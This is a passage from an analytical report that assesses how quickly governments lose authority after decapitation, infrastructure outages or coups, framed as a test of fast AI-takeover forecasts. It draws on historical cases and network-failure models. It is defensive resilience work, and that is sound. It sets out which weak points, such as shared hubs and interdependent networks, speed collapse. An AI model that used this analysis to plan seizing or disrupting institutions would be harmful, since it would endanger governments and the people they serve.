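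Iran's leaders seem to have drawn a more optimistic lesson than Mina. Political Wire's *The Paradox of Iranian Power* (2026) quotes a *Foreign Affairs* article on how the regime survived a nationwide uprising and a devastating war in the same year, and how it concluded that its revolutionary ideology had saved it. Pourostad's *Why Has the Islamic Republic Not Yet Fallen?*, an analysis in Persian for Radio Farda, argues that public discontent has repeatedly outgrown the government's ability to persuade people, but never at the same time as a split at the top or a breakdown of the security forces. On that account, the regime lasted because the security forces kept obeying, whether or not they or anyone else believed in its ideology.

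Venezuela raises the more serious possibility that a successor will obey the attacker. The chain of command survived there, and the United States used it. Washington didn't have to persuade tens of thousands of soldiers and officials to change sides, because it could put pressure on the one person they already obeyed. An attacker who wants control may prefer this to a collapse, which would leave nobody to carry out its orders. An assessor should therefore record separate estimates for collapse and for losing control of the government, because a low estimate for the first doesn't imply a low estimate for the second.

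But the pressure has limits. Rodríguez has changed oil policy but not held an election, and Iran's new leaders have made even fewer concessions. Coercion works only while the attacker can credibly threaten to attack again. An attacker with a fleet offshore can make that threat more easily than a small group that has already used its one chance at surprise.

Venezuela and Iran are also only two cases. If removing the leader brought down half of all governments, two governments would still both survive 25 percent of the time, and if it brought down 70 percent, both would survive 9 percent of the time. The two cases are therefore strong evidence only against the claim that a government almost always falls with its leader.

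Venezuela and Iran may also be unrepresentative. Both governments had been expecting an American attack, and Iran had fought a short war with Israel and the United States the previous June. A government that had not expected to lose its leader might take longer to agree on a replacement. Neither country is a pure personalist regime. Venezuela has a ruling party with more than one powerful faction, and Iran has clerical councils as well as the Revolutionary Guards. A better test of the claim would be a state whose ruler has personally chosen every commander and prevented anyone from becoming an obvious heir.

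### Iraq in 2003

Saddam Hussein's government fell within three weeks in 2003 while he was still alive, although people who expect decapitation to work sometimes cite Iraq as an example. The United States began the war on March 20 by trying to kill him, but it missed. American troops took Baghdad on April 9 while Saddam was in hiding, and they didn't capture him until December.

Iraq is very weak evidence about the effect of losing a leader, because its government collapsed in 2003 when an invading army defeated its forces and occupied its capital. In May the occupation authorities dissolved the Iraqi army, so its units could not return to duty under new leaders. In Caracas, by contrast, the Americans had left by early morning, and Venezuelan officials could return to work. Saddam's capture didn't end the fighting in Iraq, and the insurgency grew worse in 2004.

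### Choosing a number

For an established state with clear rules of succession, no invading army and no rival ready to take over, a reasonable starting estimate is that losing the leader adds between 1 and 10 percentage points to the chance of collapse within a week. The upper end comes from Jordan's results for the largest armed groups, which cover two years rather than one week. However, governments with weak support might do worse than rebels who have had to earn their support. The lower end allows for the many presidents and prime ministers whose deputies have replaced them without trouble.

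Several conditions should raise the estimate. A range of 10 to 30 points would be more sensible if the ruler has no agreed successor and controls every promotion, or if the army has already begun to negotiate its own surrenders, as Afghanistan's had. This range rests mostly on judgement. An attack is also more dangerous if it kills the deputies along with the leader, which is easier when the cabinet meets in one room, however many replacements it has named on paper.

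If insiders remove the leader and have a candidate of their own, the assessor should go back to the record of coups. Its success rates already include the effect of arresting or killing the ruler, so adding a separate allowance would count that effect twice. The record also shows that the rest of the regime often survives a successful coup.

The loss of a leader also affects how fast an institution can collapse, and a defender can measure this effect in advance. For a time, its members don't know whom to obey, and the longer this lasts, the more rounds of defection can take place. If a lawful successor needs six hours to appear on air and convince the garrisons, and a round takes three hours, a cascade can go through two rounds before anyone hears an order to stop it. If an exercise cut the delay to one hour, there wouldn't be time to complete one round.

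## Judging what the loss of communications and infrastructure does

A lawful successor can end the confusion after an attack only by reaching the people waiting for orders, which could take much longer if phones, networks or power have also failed. Forecasts of a fast AI takeover are often based on the assumption that an institution collapses when these fail. An assessor can test that assumption by finding out how much of the institution's work depends on a few systems, and what its members would do if those systems stopped.

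### Service and authority

An institution loses service when a system stops working, so that calls don't connect or salaries don't arrive. It loses authority when its members would not obey a lawful order even if it reached them. A garrison that hears nothing for a day but obeys as soon as the line is repaired has lost service without defecting.

A loss of communications or infrastructure is an interruption rather than a collapse if restoring every system at once would bring people back to work under the same superiors.

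An interruption can still cause a government to lose authority. While the government cannot communicate, a challenger can announce victory on the air with nobody to contradict it. If the failure lasts for weeks, soldiers may go hungry and unpaid, as many did in Afghanistan.

Losing only the government's communications is far more dangerous than losing everyone's, even though fewer systems are down, because people then hear only from the plotters. When everyone's communications fail, the plotters can't coordinate either, and each round of a defection cascade takes longer because units can't see what other units have done.

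### A star and a mesh

Suppose an institution has 100 offices that all communicate through one headquarters, an arrangement network scientists call a star. If ten of the 101 sites fail at random, there is about a nine in ten chance that the headquarters survives and the remaining offices can all still reach one another. But if the headquarters fails, all 100 offices are cut off from one another at once.

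The 100 offices could instead form a mesh, a ten-by-ten grid in which each office is linked to its four neighbours, with opposite edges joined so that offices on the edge also have four. Any three offices could then fail and the rest would stay connected. Cutting off a single office would require all four of its neighbours to fail.

The mesh needs 200 links instead of 100, and it is slower. If passing on an order takes ten minutes per link, headquarters can reach every office in the star in ten minutes, while an order from one office in the mesh can take up to 100 minutes to reach the furthest. This gives institutions good reason to work as stars on ordinary days, but a defender needs to know whether they have a mesh to fall back on.

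Many real networks have a few sites with a great many links and a large number with only a few. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, found that such networks tolerate random failures very well, because these usually hit sites with few links, but are extremely vulnerable to the removal of their best-connected sites. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review by Albert and Barabási, reports that a map of the Internet broke apart after losing about 3 percent of its nodes, starting with the best connected, and that a sample of 325,729 web pages did so at 6.7 percent. These maps date from the 1990s, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's Internet, but the contrast between random and targeted loss has held up.

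### How much a random network can lose

The simplest network to calculate with is a very large one with randomly placed links. Let each office have four links on average, and let *p* be the share of offices still working.

1. A message arrives at a working office and goes out again along all its other links. In a random network there are four of these on average, because offices that are easy to reach tend to have more links than most, and this exactly makes up for the link the message came in on.
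2. Of those four links, 4*p* lead to an office that still works.
3. If 4*p* is greater than 1, each office passes the message to more than one new office on average, and it can spread through a large part of the network. If 4*p* is less than 1, the message dies out.
4. The network therefore holds together until *p* falls to 1/4, when 75 percent of the offices have gone.

The size of the connected group follows from similar reasoning. Let *S* be the share of the original offices that belong to it. An office belongs if it still works and at least one of its links leads to the group, which gives

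*S* = *p*(1 − *e*^(−4*S*))

When half the offices have failed, *S* is about 40 percent, so four-fifths of the survivors can still reach one another. This connected group shrinks steadily towards zero as losses approach 75 percent, so a defender would have warning.

### Two networks that need each other

Offices also need electricity, and the electricity network needs communications to run. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2009) models two networks in which every node depends on one partner in the other network. When some nodes in the first network fail, their partners in the second fail too. That cuts other nodes in the second network off from its main group, so they also fail, along with their partners in the first. The failures go back and forth until no more nodes fail.

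A pair now survives only if it is connected in both networks, which squares the term in brackets:

*S* = *p*(1 − *e*^(−4*S*))²

If *p* is below about 0.61, the only solution is zero, so the whole system collapses abruptly once about 39 percent of the nodes in one network have failed.

| Share lost at random | Single network: share still connected | Two interdependent networks: share still working |
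|---|---|---|
| 25% | 71% | 64% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The difference between the rows for 38 and 39 percent should concern a defender, because at 38 percent the system is damaged but still working. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) treats this abrupt failure as the main contrast with isolated networks, which fail gradually. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few very well-connected nodes, which protects a single network against random failure, makes interdependent networks more fragile.

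A later paper with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), gives the example of power stations and the servers that control them, where the failure of one station blacks out more than half the system. It also covers networks that only partly depend on each other, where the collapse becomes gradual again if few enough nodes rely on a node in the other network. Backup generators help in this way, since an office with its own power can withstand a grid failure for as long as its fuel lasts.

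### Where the analogy fails

These percentages are not forecasts for a ministry or an army. In the model, a node stops working when it loses contact with the main group, but a police station that loses contact with the capital keeps policing. The model also leaves out improvised connections. Two offices that normally communicate through headquarters can phone each other directly if they have the number. Nor does the model include repair, so it can't distinguish a failure that lasts ten minutes from one that lasts a month.

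All of this makes people more resilient than the model suggests, but they can also be less resilient. The link between two offices consists of habit, trust and a legal right to give instructions, and it can break while the phones still work. An officer may hear the new defence minister clearly and not believe that the voice is real. If headquarters is gone, a hundred offices with working phones may still disagree about which of them is in charge.

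The theory gives the assessor a reason to suspect hidden dependence. A main line and its apparent backup may need the same power supply, contractor or software, and both will fail if it does.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. Spanish time on April 28, 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity within seconds. Grid operators restored Portugal's transmission network by about midnight and Spain's by about 4 a.m., more than 15 hours after the blackout began. Trains stopped with passengers on board, traffic lights and card payments failed, and mobile phone service faded as the batteries at the masts ran down.

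The two governments kept working. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, addressed the country during the blackout, and many people followed the news on battery-powered radios. The interior ministry deployed 30,000 police officers. Several regions asked the central government to take over managing the emergency, which suggests that their leaders did not think the state was dissolving.

The Spanish government's inquiry found no evidence of a cyberattack. An expert panel set up by Europe's association of grid operators traced the blackout to a cascade of excessive voltages, in which power plants disconnected one after another and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. The government, the grid operator and the power companies disagreed about who should have prevented it.

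The physical failure spread in seconds, faster than most takeover scenarios require. Disobedience did not spread with it, probably because no rival was claiming power and everyone expected the lights to come back on.

### The United States, November 2026

On November 13, 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. According to the agency's account in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), a flood of data had disrupted radar feeds and radio communications at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. All of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely.

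During the November national ground stop, some radar and radio channels kept working, and controllers could still track aircraft and talk to them. The FAA's statement that it was not a full outage therefore fits the facts better than NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), which describes the result as a complete shutdown.

The ground stop was itself an exercise of authority. Officials who could no longer rely on their equipment gave a very expensive order, and the airlines obeyed it. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* page describes the stop as a precaution. Recovery took much longer than the outage. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days.

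The FAA found no sign of an attack, but the companies involved still disagree about the cause. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that maintains the network, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a technician forced the change through despite a fault on the main fibre line, and that this set off a cascade on the backup copper line. *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground stop* (Funk, 2026) reports that the router's manufacturer believes the device worked as the installer had configured it.

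On any of these accounts, the backup gave little protection because trouble on one line spread to the other. Funk reports that technicians had installed the same devices at least 68 times without a problem, but that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4 percent per installation. Hanson (2026) notes in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that L3Harris had completed only a little over 70 percent of the planned move to fibre.

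Four days after the ground stop, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government secrets, had trouble with its classified internal network. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency staggered arrivals at its headquarters and closed the site to most employees by evening. The network was working again the next day, but managers still limited how many people came in because logging in put the most strain on it. *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the network appeared to be fixed by November 20.

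The NSA said its mission-critical capabilities were fully operational throughout, and Matishak's anonymous source agreed that classified work continued. Outsiders can't check this, and a spy agency would be unlikely to announce that it had lost such capabilities. But the NSA could clearly still give its staff instructions, since it told them when to stay away and when to come back.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart after staff patched security flaws in PHP, a programming language. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI had helped find flaws in PHP. Matishak writes that it was unknown whether AI or people had found the PHP flaw behind the NSA's trouble.

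Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and United Airlines also had outages within about a week. Together, the failures looked much like the start of a coordinated attack. Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, called them "too coincidental" and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official view. Clayton told Congress that the failures were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues found no evidence to the contrary. They also report a real cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system, which added to the confusion. Officials who have to act in the first hour will not know whether they are facing an attack or unrelated failures, so their emergency procedures shouldn't depend on knowing the cause.

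### What the outages can't test

These outages are good evidence that losing a major system for hours or days doesn't by itself end a government's authority. They are weaker evidence about an attack, because an attacker, unlike an accident, could adapt to the repairs and cause a second failure just as the first was ending. The American network stabilized after L3Harris blocked two sites, but it might not have if someone had been working against the engineers.

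No one was trying to seize power during the outage in Spain. Fifteen hours without phones mostly disrupted commuting there, but could decide the outcome of a coup attempt. A closer comparison is Russia's 2022 assault on Kyiv, which began with a disruption of satellite communications.

### What officials and researchers expect from AI

The main official warning of 2026 is *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a June 22 statement signed by the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). They expect the most advanced AI models to transform both attack and defence, and write that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They also say AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use by an attacker.

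The agencies make a strong claim about speed but a much more limited one about consequences. They address business leaders and warn of "major operational and financial crises". They give no figures, don't mention critical infrastructure by name, and don't suggest that an attack could bring down a government. They assume that breaches will occur and ask leaders to practise containing them and recovering quickly. Two days later the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the call and named critical infrastructure among the sectors it works with.

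Among other measures, the agencies recommend patching faster and dealing with outdated systems. Both are sensible, but the NSA's outage followed a round of patching, and the FAA's began while a contractor was replacing old copper lines. As AI finds flaws faster, institutions will have to rush more of these changes and will probably cause more outages themselves. An assessor should count these outages among AI's effects on infrastructure, even if no attacker is involved.

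*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, deals directly with advanced AI in critical infrastructure and covers how failures spread as well as how they start. Organisations that seem independent may rely on the same AI model, data or supplier, and a fault in it would then reach all of them at once. In the terms used above, these organisations appear to form a mesh but share a hub that has not been identified.

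In the main example, which is hypothetical, an AI assistant at an electricity company works from corrupted information and recommends a plausible but unsafe action. A tired operator under time pressure accepts the advice, and other tools then reuse the same bad information, which delays the recovery. This is harder to deal with than a blackout because no system has gone down, and people start using their fallback only when they know that the main system has failed.

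The survey sorts and connects findings from earlier work, so it gives no basis for estimating how likely any of this is. Its most useful suggestion for an assessor is to measure how long an organisation takes to contain a failure after detecting it. It also recommends limiting what an AI system can do without human approval, so that a single error can do less damage.

### Examining an institution

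The assessor can start with what the institution needs to keep obeying its lawful leaders: a way to send orders, a way to check that they are genuine, pay, and electricity. The staff who run each of these should be able to name the main system, the fallback, and what the fallback needs. The table shows invented answers for a small ministry.

| Function | Main system | Fallback | What the fallback needs | How long it lasts |
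|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending orders | Office network | Radio | Generators | 3 days |
| Checking orders | Online login | Printed codes | Staff trained to use them | 30 days |
| Paying staff | Bank transfers | Cash reserve | Vehicles and guards | 14 days |
| Electricity | National grid | Generators | Fuel deliveries | 3 days |

The ministry seems to have four separate fallbacks, but the radio depends on the generators, so both would stop working on the third day. If repairs normally take a day, a grid failure would interrupt service and do little else. If they could take a week, the ministry should buy more fuel before it buys another radio. People tend to be optimistic in written answers, so the assessor should ask for an exercise in which staff switch off the main system and work without it for a day.

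For an established state with no rival ready to take power, an outage of less than a day probably adds less than one percentage point to the chance of collapse within a week. This figure is a judgement, because a handful of outages is too few to establish a number that low. The estimate should rise once an outage lasts longer than the stocks of fuel, food and cash, and most where soldiers already doubt that the government will survive.

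If plotters caused the outage, the assessor should again start from the record of coups, and add to the resulting estimate only if the attacker could silence far more channels than past plotters did, or keep them silent for longer.

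## Checking the features that slow or speed collapse

Two governments can both lose their leader and phone lines yet fare very differently. Nine features explain much of the difference: succession depth, pre-delegation, independent ways to verify orders, habits of lawful refusal, dispersed authority, counterbalancing, pay and supply, public legitimacy, and prior warning. An assessor can check most of them before any attack. Some make collapse less likely and others slow it, but all involve trade-offs.

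Much of the evidence comes from governments that survived. An institution can survive because it is strong or because its attacker blundered, and if the attacker blundered, the next attempt may succeed.

### Successors and standing orders

Succession depth and pre-delegation, both of which Iran had in 2026, keep people from being left without orders. The United States has published more about this kind of planning than most countries. Under the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, the Speaker of the House comes after the vice president, followed by the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the cabinet, starting with the secretary of state. With 15 departments, the line has 18 people, including the vice president. Most of them work in Washington, so one cabinet member stays away when the others gather at the Capitol for the president's annual address.

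A department needs more than a list of successors to keep running. In May 2007, President George W. Bush issued National Security Presidential Directive 51, which required departments to plan for an attack without warning, spread out their leaders, staff and equipment, and write down in advance who would take over which powers. Each department had to be able to work fully from an alternate site within 12 hours of activating its plan and keep its essential functions going for up to 30 days. President Barack Obama replaced the directive in 2016 with one whose text is not public.

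The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) turned the policy into instructions in Federal Continuity Directive 1 (January 2017). Agencies should have at least three successors for each key post where possible. They also need a plan for devolution, the transfer of an agency's legal authority and duties to other staff elsewhere. Under FEMA's guidance, leaders can order the transfer, or it can take effect automatically when headquarters goes silent. Automatic transfer matters more in a decapitation attempt, because the people who would give the order may be dead or in custody.

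The federal 12-hour limit suits a hurricane better than a coup. The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey was over in less than half a day, so an agency could meet the limit and still be out of action for the entire attempt.

Two emergencies have tested American arrangements for succession and command. After a gunman wounded President Ronald Reagan in March 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he was in control at the White House and wrongly described himself as next in line after the vice president, although the law was clear. The 9/11 Commission found that on September 11, 2001, permission to shoot down hijacked aircraft never reached the fighter pilots sent from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia. Pilots from Andrews, near Washington, took off with much looser instructions from the Secret Service, which bypassed the military chain of command. The government was never close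 to collapse on either day, but the confusion lasted for hours.

The evidence that succession plans prevent collapse is fairly weak, since nobody has compared similar governments with and without them. The plans pose little risk to a democracy, but they are more dangerous for a dictator, who may fear that a named heir will try to seize power early.

### Checking whether an order is real

A unit that can verify an order through a second channel is harder to fool, which protects any regime, including a murderous one. On July 20, 1944, Major Otto Ernst Remer's battalion sealed off Berlin's government quarter on orders from officers plotting to overthrow Hitler. Goebbels then put Remer on the telephone to Hitler, and Remer recognised his voice and turned his troops against the plotters.

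Suppose a forged order has a one in ten chance of passing a check. Its chance of passing two such checks is one in a hundred if they are independent. If both checks run through the same compromised network, its chance of passing both may still be one in ten, no matter how much paperwork they require.

Verification also delays genuine orders. If an order passes through four levels of command and each spends ten minutes checking it, the troops at the bottom get it 40 minutes late. The best evidence on verification comes from a few dramatic episodes like Remer's, so an assessor should trust an exercise more than the historical record.

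### Germany, March 1920

Officials can also refuse an order they know is real. In 1920 plotters captured the German capital quite easily but could not get the officials there to work for them.

The trouble began on February 29, when Defence Minister Gustav Noske ordered two of the Freikorps, volunteer units of former servicemen, to disband. One was the Ehrhardt Naval Brigade, which had 5,000 to 6,000 men near Berlin, according to *Overthrowing the government*. General Walther von Lüttwitz, one of the army's most senior officers, refused to give up the brigade.

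On March 13 the brigade marched into central Berlin and occupied government buildings. Wolfgang Kapp, a far-right politician, proclaimed himself chancellor. *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch in Berlin 1920*, from German History in Documents and Images, notes that some officers refused to obey the plotters, but the army did nothing to stop the putsch.

The elected ministers escaped, and the trade unions called a general strike. By March 15 Berlin had no traffic, electricity, gas or water. German History in Documents and Images puts the number of strikers nationwide at more than 12 million. Ministry officials refused to follow the plotters' instructions, and the Reichsbank, the central bank, refused to pay the plotters. On March 17 Kapp and Lüttwitz gave up, and both went abroad.

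Kapp completed step two of the argument for rapid takeover but failed at step four. He held the buildings, but the people needed to run them wouldn't obey him. A forecaster might count the failure of power and water as a sign of a collapsing state, but it hurt Kapp more than the government.

Kapp's lack of popular support is the best rival explanation, since so unpopular a putsch might have failed against any civil service. But plotters don't need to be popular if everyone else stands aside, as Jerry Rawlings showed in Ghana, and in Berlin the army did stand aside. If the officials had done the same, Kapp might have stayed long enough to look permanent. The officials and strikers therefore deserve most of the credit, and the army almost none. Because the officials and strikers acted in the same few days, nobody can say which group mattered more.

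People who can stop a usurper from governing can usually do the same to a lawful government. After the putsch ended, unions continued the strike until March 22 to press their own demands, and the government used troops to suppress strikes in industrial areas. German History in Documents and Images concludes that this weakened the democratic government.

Lawful refusal is also much weaker against someone who takes office legally. Many German officials who would not work for Kapp later worked for Hitler, whom President Paul von Hindenburg appointed chancellor in 1933.

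### South Korea, December 2024

In South Korea, the attempt came from the lawfully elected president, so succession plans were useless. Officers who checked their orders would have found them genuine.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| December 3, about 10:27 p.m. | President Yoon Suk Yeol declares martial law on television |
| 11 p.m. | A military decree bans political activity, including parliament's |
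| About 11:50 p.m. | Special forces begin landing by helicopter at the National Assembly |
| December 4, about 12:30 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| About 1 a.m. | All 190 members present vote to demand an end to martial law |
| About 4:30 a.m. | Yoon agrees to lift it |

The most important feature was a constitutional rule that the president must end martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demand it. Members climbed fences to get past the police, and staff piled furniture against the doors. Television showed the vote live, which made it common knowledge among officers that the order had lost its legal basis.

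Soldiers and police who were slow to obey gave parliament time to vote. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who ran operations at the Capital Defense Command, testified that he held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him why they were flying. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he received an order to drag out lawmakers and that he told follow-up troops not to cross the bridge to the parliament. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively.

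The officers in 2024 had reason to expect that obeying an illegal order might land them in prison, even if the coup succeeded for a while. In 1996, South Korean courts had convicted two former presidents, Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo, for their part in the military takeover of 1979 and 1980.

Yoon's poor preparation is a serious alternative explanation. Few people knew the plan, many soldiers learned their mission on the way, and the force that reached parliament was small. The motion needed 151 votes and would have failed if 40 fewer members had got inside. If Yoon had sent more troops an hour earlier, he might have prevented the vote.

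But soldiers were inside the building for about half an hour before the vote and chose not to use lethal force to stop it. Defeating a better plan would have required the same restraint. Parliament, the soldiers and the crowd outside probably deserve somewhat more than half the credit. Their success is good evidence that a clear rule and reluctant soldiers can stop a self-coup, but weaker evidence that they would stop one whose planners had recruited willing troops beforehand.

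Soldiers who judge orders for themselves may judge wrongly, or refuse lawful orders they dislike. A specific rule reduces that risk because it requires less judgment. In Seoul, soldiers could understand the National Assembly's 190 to 0 vote to lift martial law without having to interpret democratic principles.

### Kyiv, February and March 2022

Russia's attempt on Kyiv combined decapitation with invasion. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) describes captured orders for a ten-day campaign. The planners meant to kill Ukraine's executive leadership, capture its parliament and use pro-Russian members to forbid resistance. They assumed that most Ukrainians were apathetic and that removing the leaders would let sympathisers speak up.

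| Date and local time | Event |
|---|---|
| Week before the invasion | Ukraine disperses ammunition, and police arrest dozens of suspected saboteurs |
| February 23 | Police block runways around Kyiv with vehicles and mines |
| February 24, about 5 a.m. | Missile strikes and a cyberattack on a satellite network begin |
| About 11 a.m. | Russian airborne troops reach Hostomel airport, ten kilometres from the city |
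| About 1 p.m. | They hold the airfield, but their reinforcements don't land |
| That night | Ukrainian forces retake the airfield, wreck the runway and withdraw |
| February 25 | A Russian armoured column arrives, and President Volodymyr Zelensky films himself in central Kyiv with senior officials |
| Next three weeks | Russian forces try to cross the Irpin River into the city |
| By April 2 | Russian forces leave the Kyiv area |

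The landing at Hostomel was the nearest Russia came to a quick decapitation. The Modern War Institute's *Urban Warfare Project Case Study 12 Battle of Kyiv* describes fewer than 200 National Guard defenders, mostly rear-echelon conscripts under financial officers, who held out for two hours. Up to 4,000 more Russian soldiers had boarded transport planes, but Russia called off the flights, perhaps because of runway damage, helicopter losses or the delay. The think tank CNAS (2023) also credits the conscripts and supporting artillery with denying Russia an air bridge.

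Details of the landing remain uncertain. The Modern War Institute counts about 34 helicopters, while Zabrodskyi and colleagues describe two waves of ten. But in both accounts, the airfield never became a route for rapid reinforcement.

#### The president and the phones

Russia expected Ukraine's officials to run or be caught. Zelensky stayed, and the video of February 25 showed the country that he and his closest colleagues were alive, free and still in Kyiv. This gave officials who wondered whether everyone else was about to leave some reason to think others would stay.

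His decision to stay can't fully explain why the government survived, because the landing had failed the day before. He had addressed the nation on the first morning, but the defenders at Hostomel were fighting before anyone could know how long he would stay. His decision probably mattered more over the following weeks, when Kyiv needed volunteers and the government needed provincial officials to keep working.

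The Russians also tried to persuade the army to defect. Zabrodskyi and colleagues report that many Ukrainian generals received personal messages from Russian commanders urging them to surrender, and that almost all colonels and other senior officers received similar ones from anonymous numbers. The campaign failed. Singh's theory suggests one reason besides loyalty, which is that a colonel can't learn from a private message what the other colonels will do.

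The satellite attack tested communications. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that it disabled most of the previously active modems in Ukraine on one part of the network, affecting several thousand customers there, and tens of thousands of modems elsewhere in Europe. The network was largely stable within hours, but some customers needed new modems, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March.

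Viasat reports that the attack had no effect on the government users it managed directly, but it could still have affected the Ukrainian military, since soldiers can also use a consumer service. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber security official, first described a huge loss of communications and later said that the military had relied mainly on land lines. If the later account is right, Ukraine survived the outage because it had another channel, so the case is weak evidence of what happens when every channel fails.

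#### How much credit Ukraine deserves

Zabrodskyi and colleagues list many Russian mistakes. Most units received their orders only 24 hours before the invasion. Some followed maps so old that whole towns were missing, and many soldiers arrived in towns with unloaded weapons. The planners had no alternative if the invasion did not succeed quickly. CSIS's *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* also puts poor planning, logistics and readiness first, and the Kyiv Independent even headlined a 2024 article *Russia's failure to take Kyiv was pure luck*. Areh (2026), in *On the Front Lines of Kyiv*, attributes the outcome at Hostomel to both Ukrainian resistance and Russian missteps.

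Zabrodskyi and colleagues think the plan could have worked if Russia had carried it out competently. Two of the four took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, and much of their data is secret, so readers can't check it. But Ukrainian insiders would have little reason to exaggerate how close Russia came to succeeding.

Kherson and Melitopol, in southern Ukraine, had the same president, laws and warning as Kyiv, but both fell with little fighting. Ukraine had no major units guarding the approach from Crimea, and legitimate institutions were not enough to hold the cities without them.

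Ukraine's institutions perhaps deserve somewhat less than half the credit for Kyiv's survival in the first three days, and more for its survival in the following weeks. A better-prepared attacker might have taken the capital but would then have had to govern it, and the Russian planners seem to have misjudged governing the city even more badly than capturing it.

### Authority outside the capital

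Dispersed authority means local bodies have the legal power, money and staff to act without the capital. An attacker who removes the national leadership then has to win over or occupy many other places. Starting in 2014, Ukraine strengthened local authority by merging small communities into 1,469 municipalities with wider powers and more tax revenue.

*Explaining Ukraine's Resilience to Russia's Invasion* (Darkovich, Savisko and Rabinovych, 2023) surveyed 474 municipalities about whether they had suspended services, and 138 about their preparations and later adaptation. Municipalities that raised more of their own income were better prepared. Those that had signed cooperation agreements with more partners were more likely to keep services running.

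Urban municipalities were better prepared on paper, but more of them stopped administrative services entirely when the war began, which suggests that resources don't guarantee resilience. Interviews with local leaders suggested that some were waiting for instructions from the central government or had no emergency plan. They had the authority to act but didn't know when to use it, a gap that pre-delegation could have filled.

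The surveys covered about 33 and 10 percent of municipalities, and those in the worst trouble may have been the least able to answer. They also measured garbage collection and paperwork more than obedience. Still, they are better evidence than a story about one heroic mayor. Keudel and Huss (2026) argue that Ukraine's resilience came from many centres of authority working together, contrary to the common belief that emergencies demand strict central control.

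When authority is dispersed, the capital may not be able to make local bodies do what it wants. In a long war, governments usually try to get some of that control back. *Ukrainian decentralization under martial law* (Rabinovych, Brik and colleagues, 2025) studies how Ukraine's local governments have adapted to prolonged martial law, which changed the legal rules they work under.

### Dividing the armed forces

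Counterbalancing is an old defence against coups. A ruler who fears the army creates a presidential guard, militarised police or a militia outside the army's command, so that no single force can seize power unopposed.

The best study of whether counterbalancing works is by the political scientist Erica De Bruin. In an interview about the resulting book, De Bruin (2021, *6+1 Questions*) describes a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, built from more than 2,200 sources. It records who supervises each force and how it is staffed, equipped and deployed. De Bruin also examined 16 coup attempts in detail, of which 12 failed and 4 succeeded. That 75 percent failure rate is not an estimate for coups in general, because the cases were meant to show how counterbalancing works.

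The findings are mixed for rulers:

1. Coup attempts are less likely to succeed against a government that counterbalances.
2. Such governments don't face fewer attempts.
3. Creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.
4. A coup attempt is more likely to turn into a civil war when an armed counterweight exists.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested two explanations for the first finding. Separate forces might make it harder for plotters to coordinate, or they might give some soldiers a reason to resist. The case studies mostly supported the second explanation. For example, a presidential guard can expect a new junta to disband it, so its members may resist to keep their jobs.

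In the original two-battalion game, commander B preferred joining a coup to standing alone against it. But if B commands a guard that the plotters would abolish, B may prefer to fight even when A defects. In that case, both battalions defecting is no longer a stable outcome. A stays loyal if A understands this, but if A misjudges B, the two battalions start shooting at each other.

A blocked coup can become a war. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* summarises De Bruin's comparison of two coups in the Dominican Republic, one bloodless in 1963 and one that grew into a civil war in 1965. De Bruin's earlier project description, *How Coups Escalate to Civil War* (2016), estimates that about 25 percent of civil wars begin with splits in the security forces after a failed coup. The share of failed coups that lead to civil war is a different figure. If a period had 100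 civil wars and 230 failed coups, for example, the estimate would imply 25 wars from 230 failures, or about 11 percent.

A ruler also has to get through the period when the new force is provoking the old one. The numbers here are invented, but they show the trade-off:

- Before: a 4 percent yearly chance of an attempt × a 50 percent chance of success = a 2 percent risk of losing power.
- First year with a new force: 7 percent × 30 percent = 2.1 percent.
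- Later years, if attempts return to normal: 4 percent × 30 percent = 1.2 percent.

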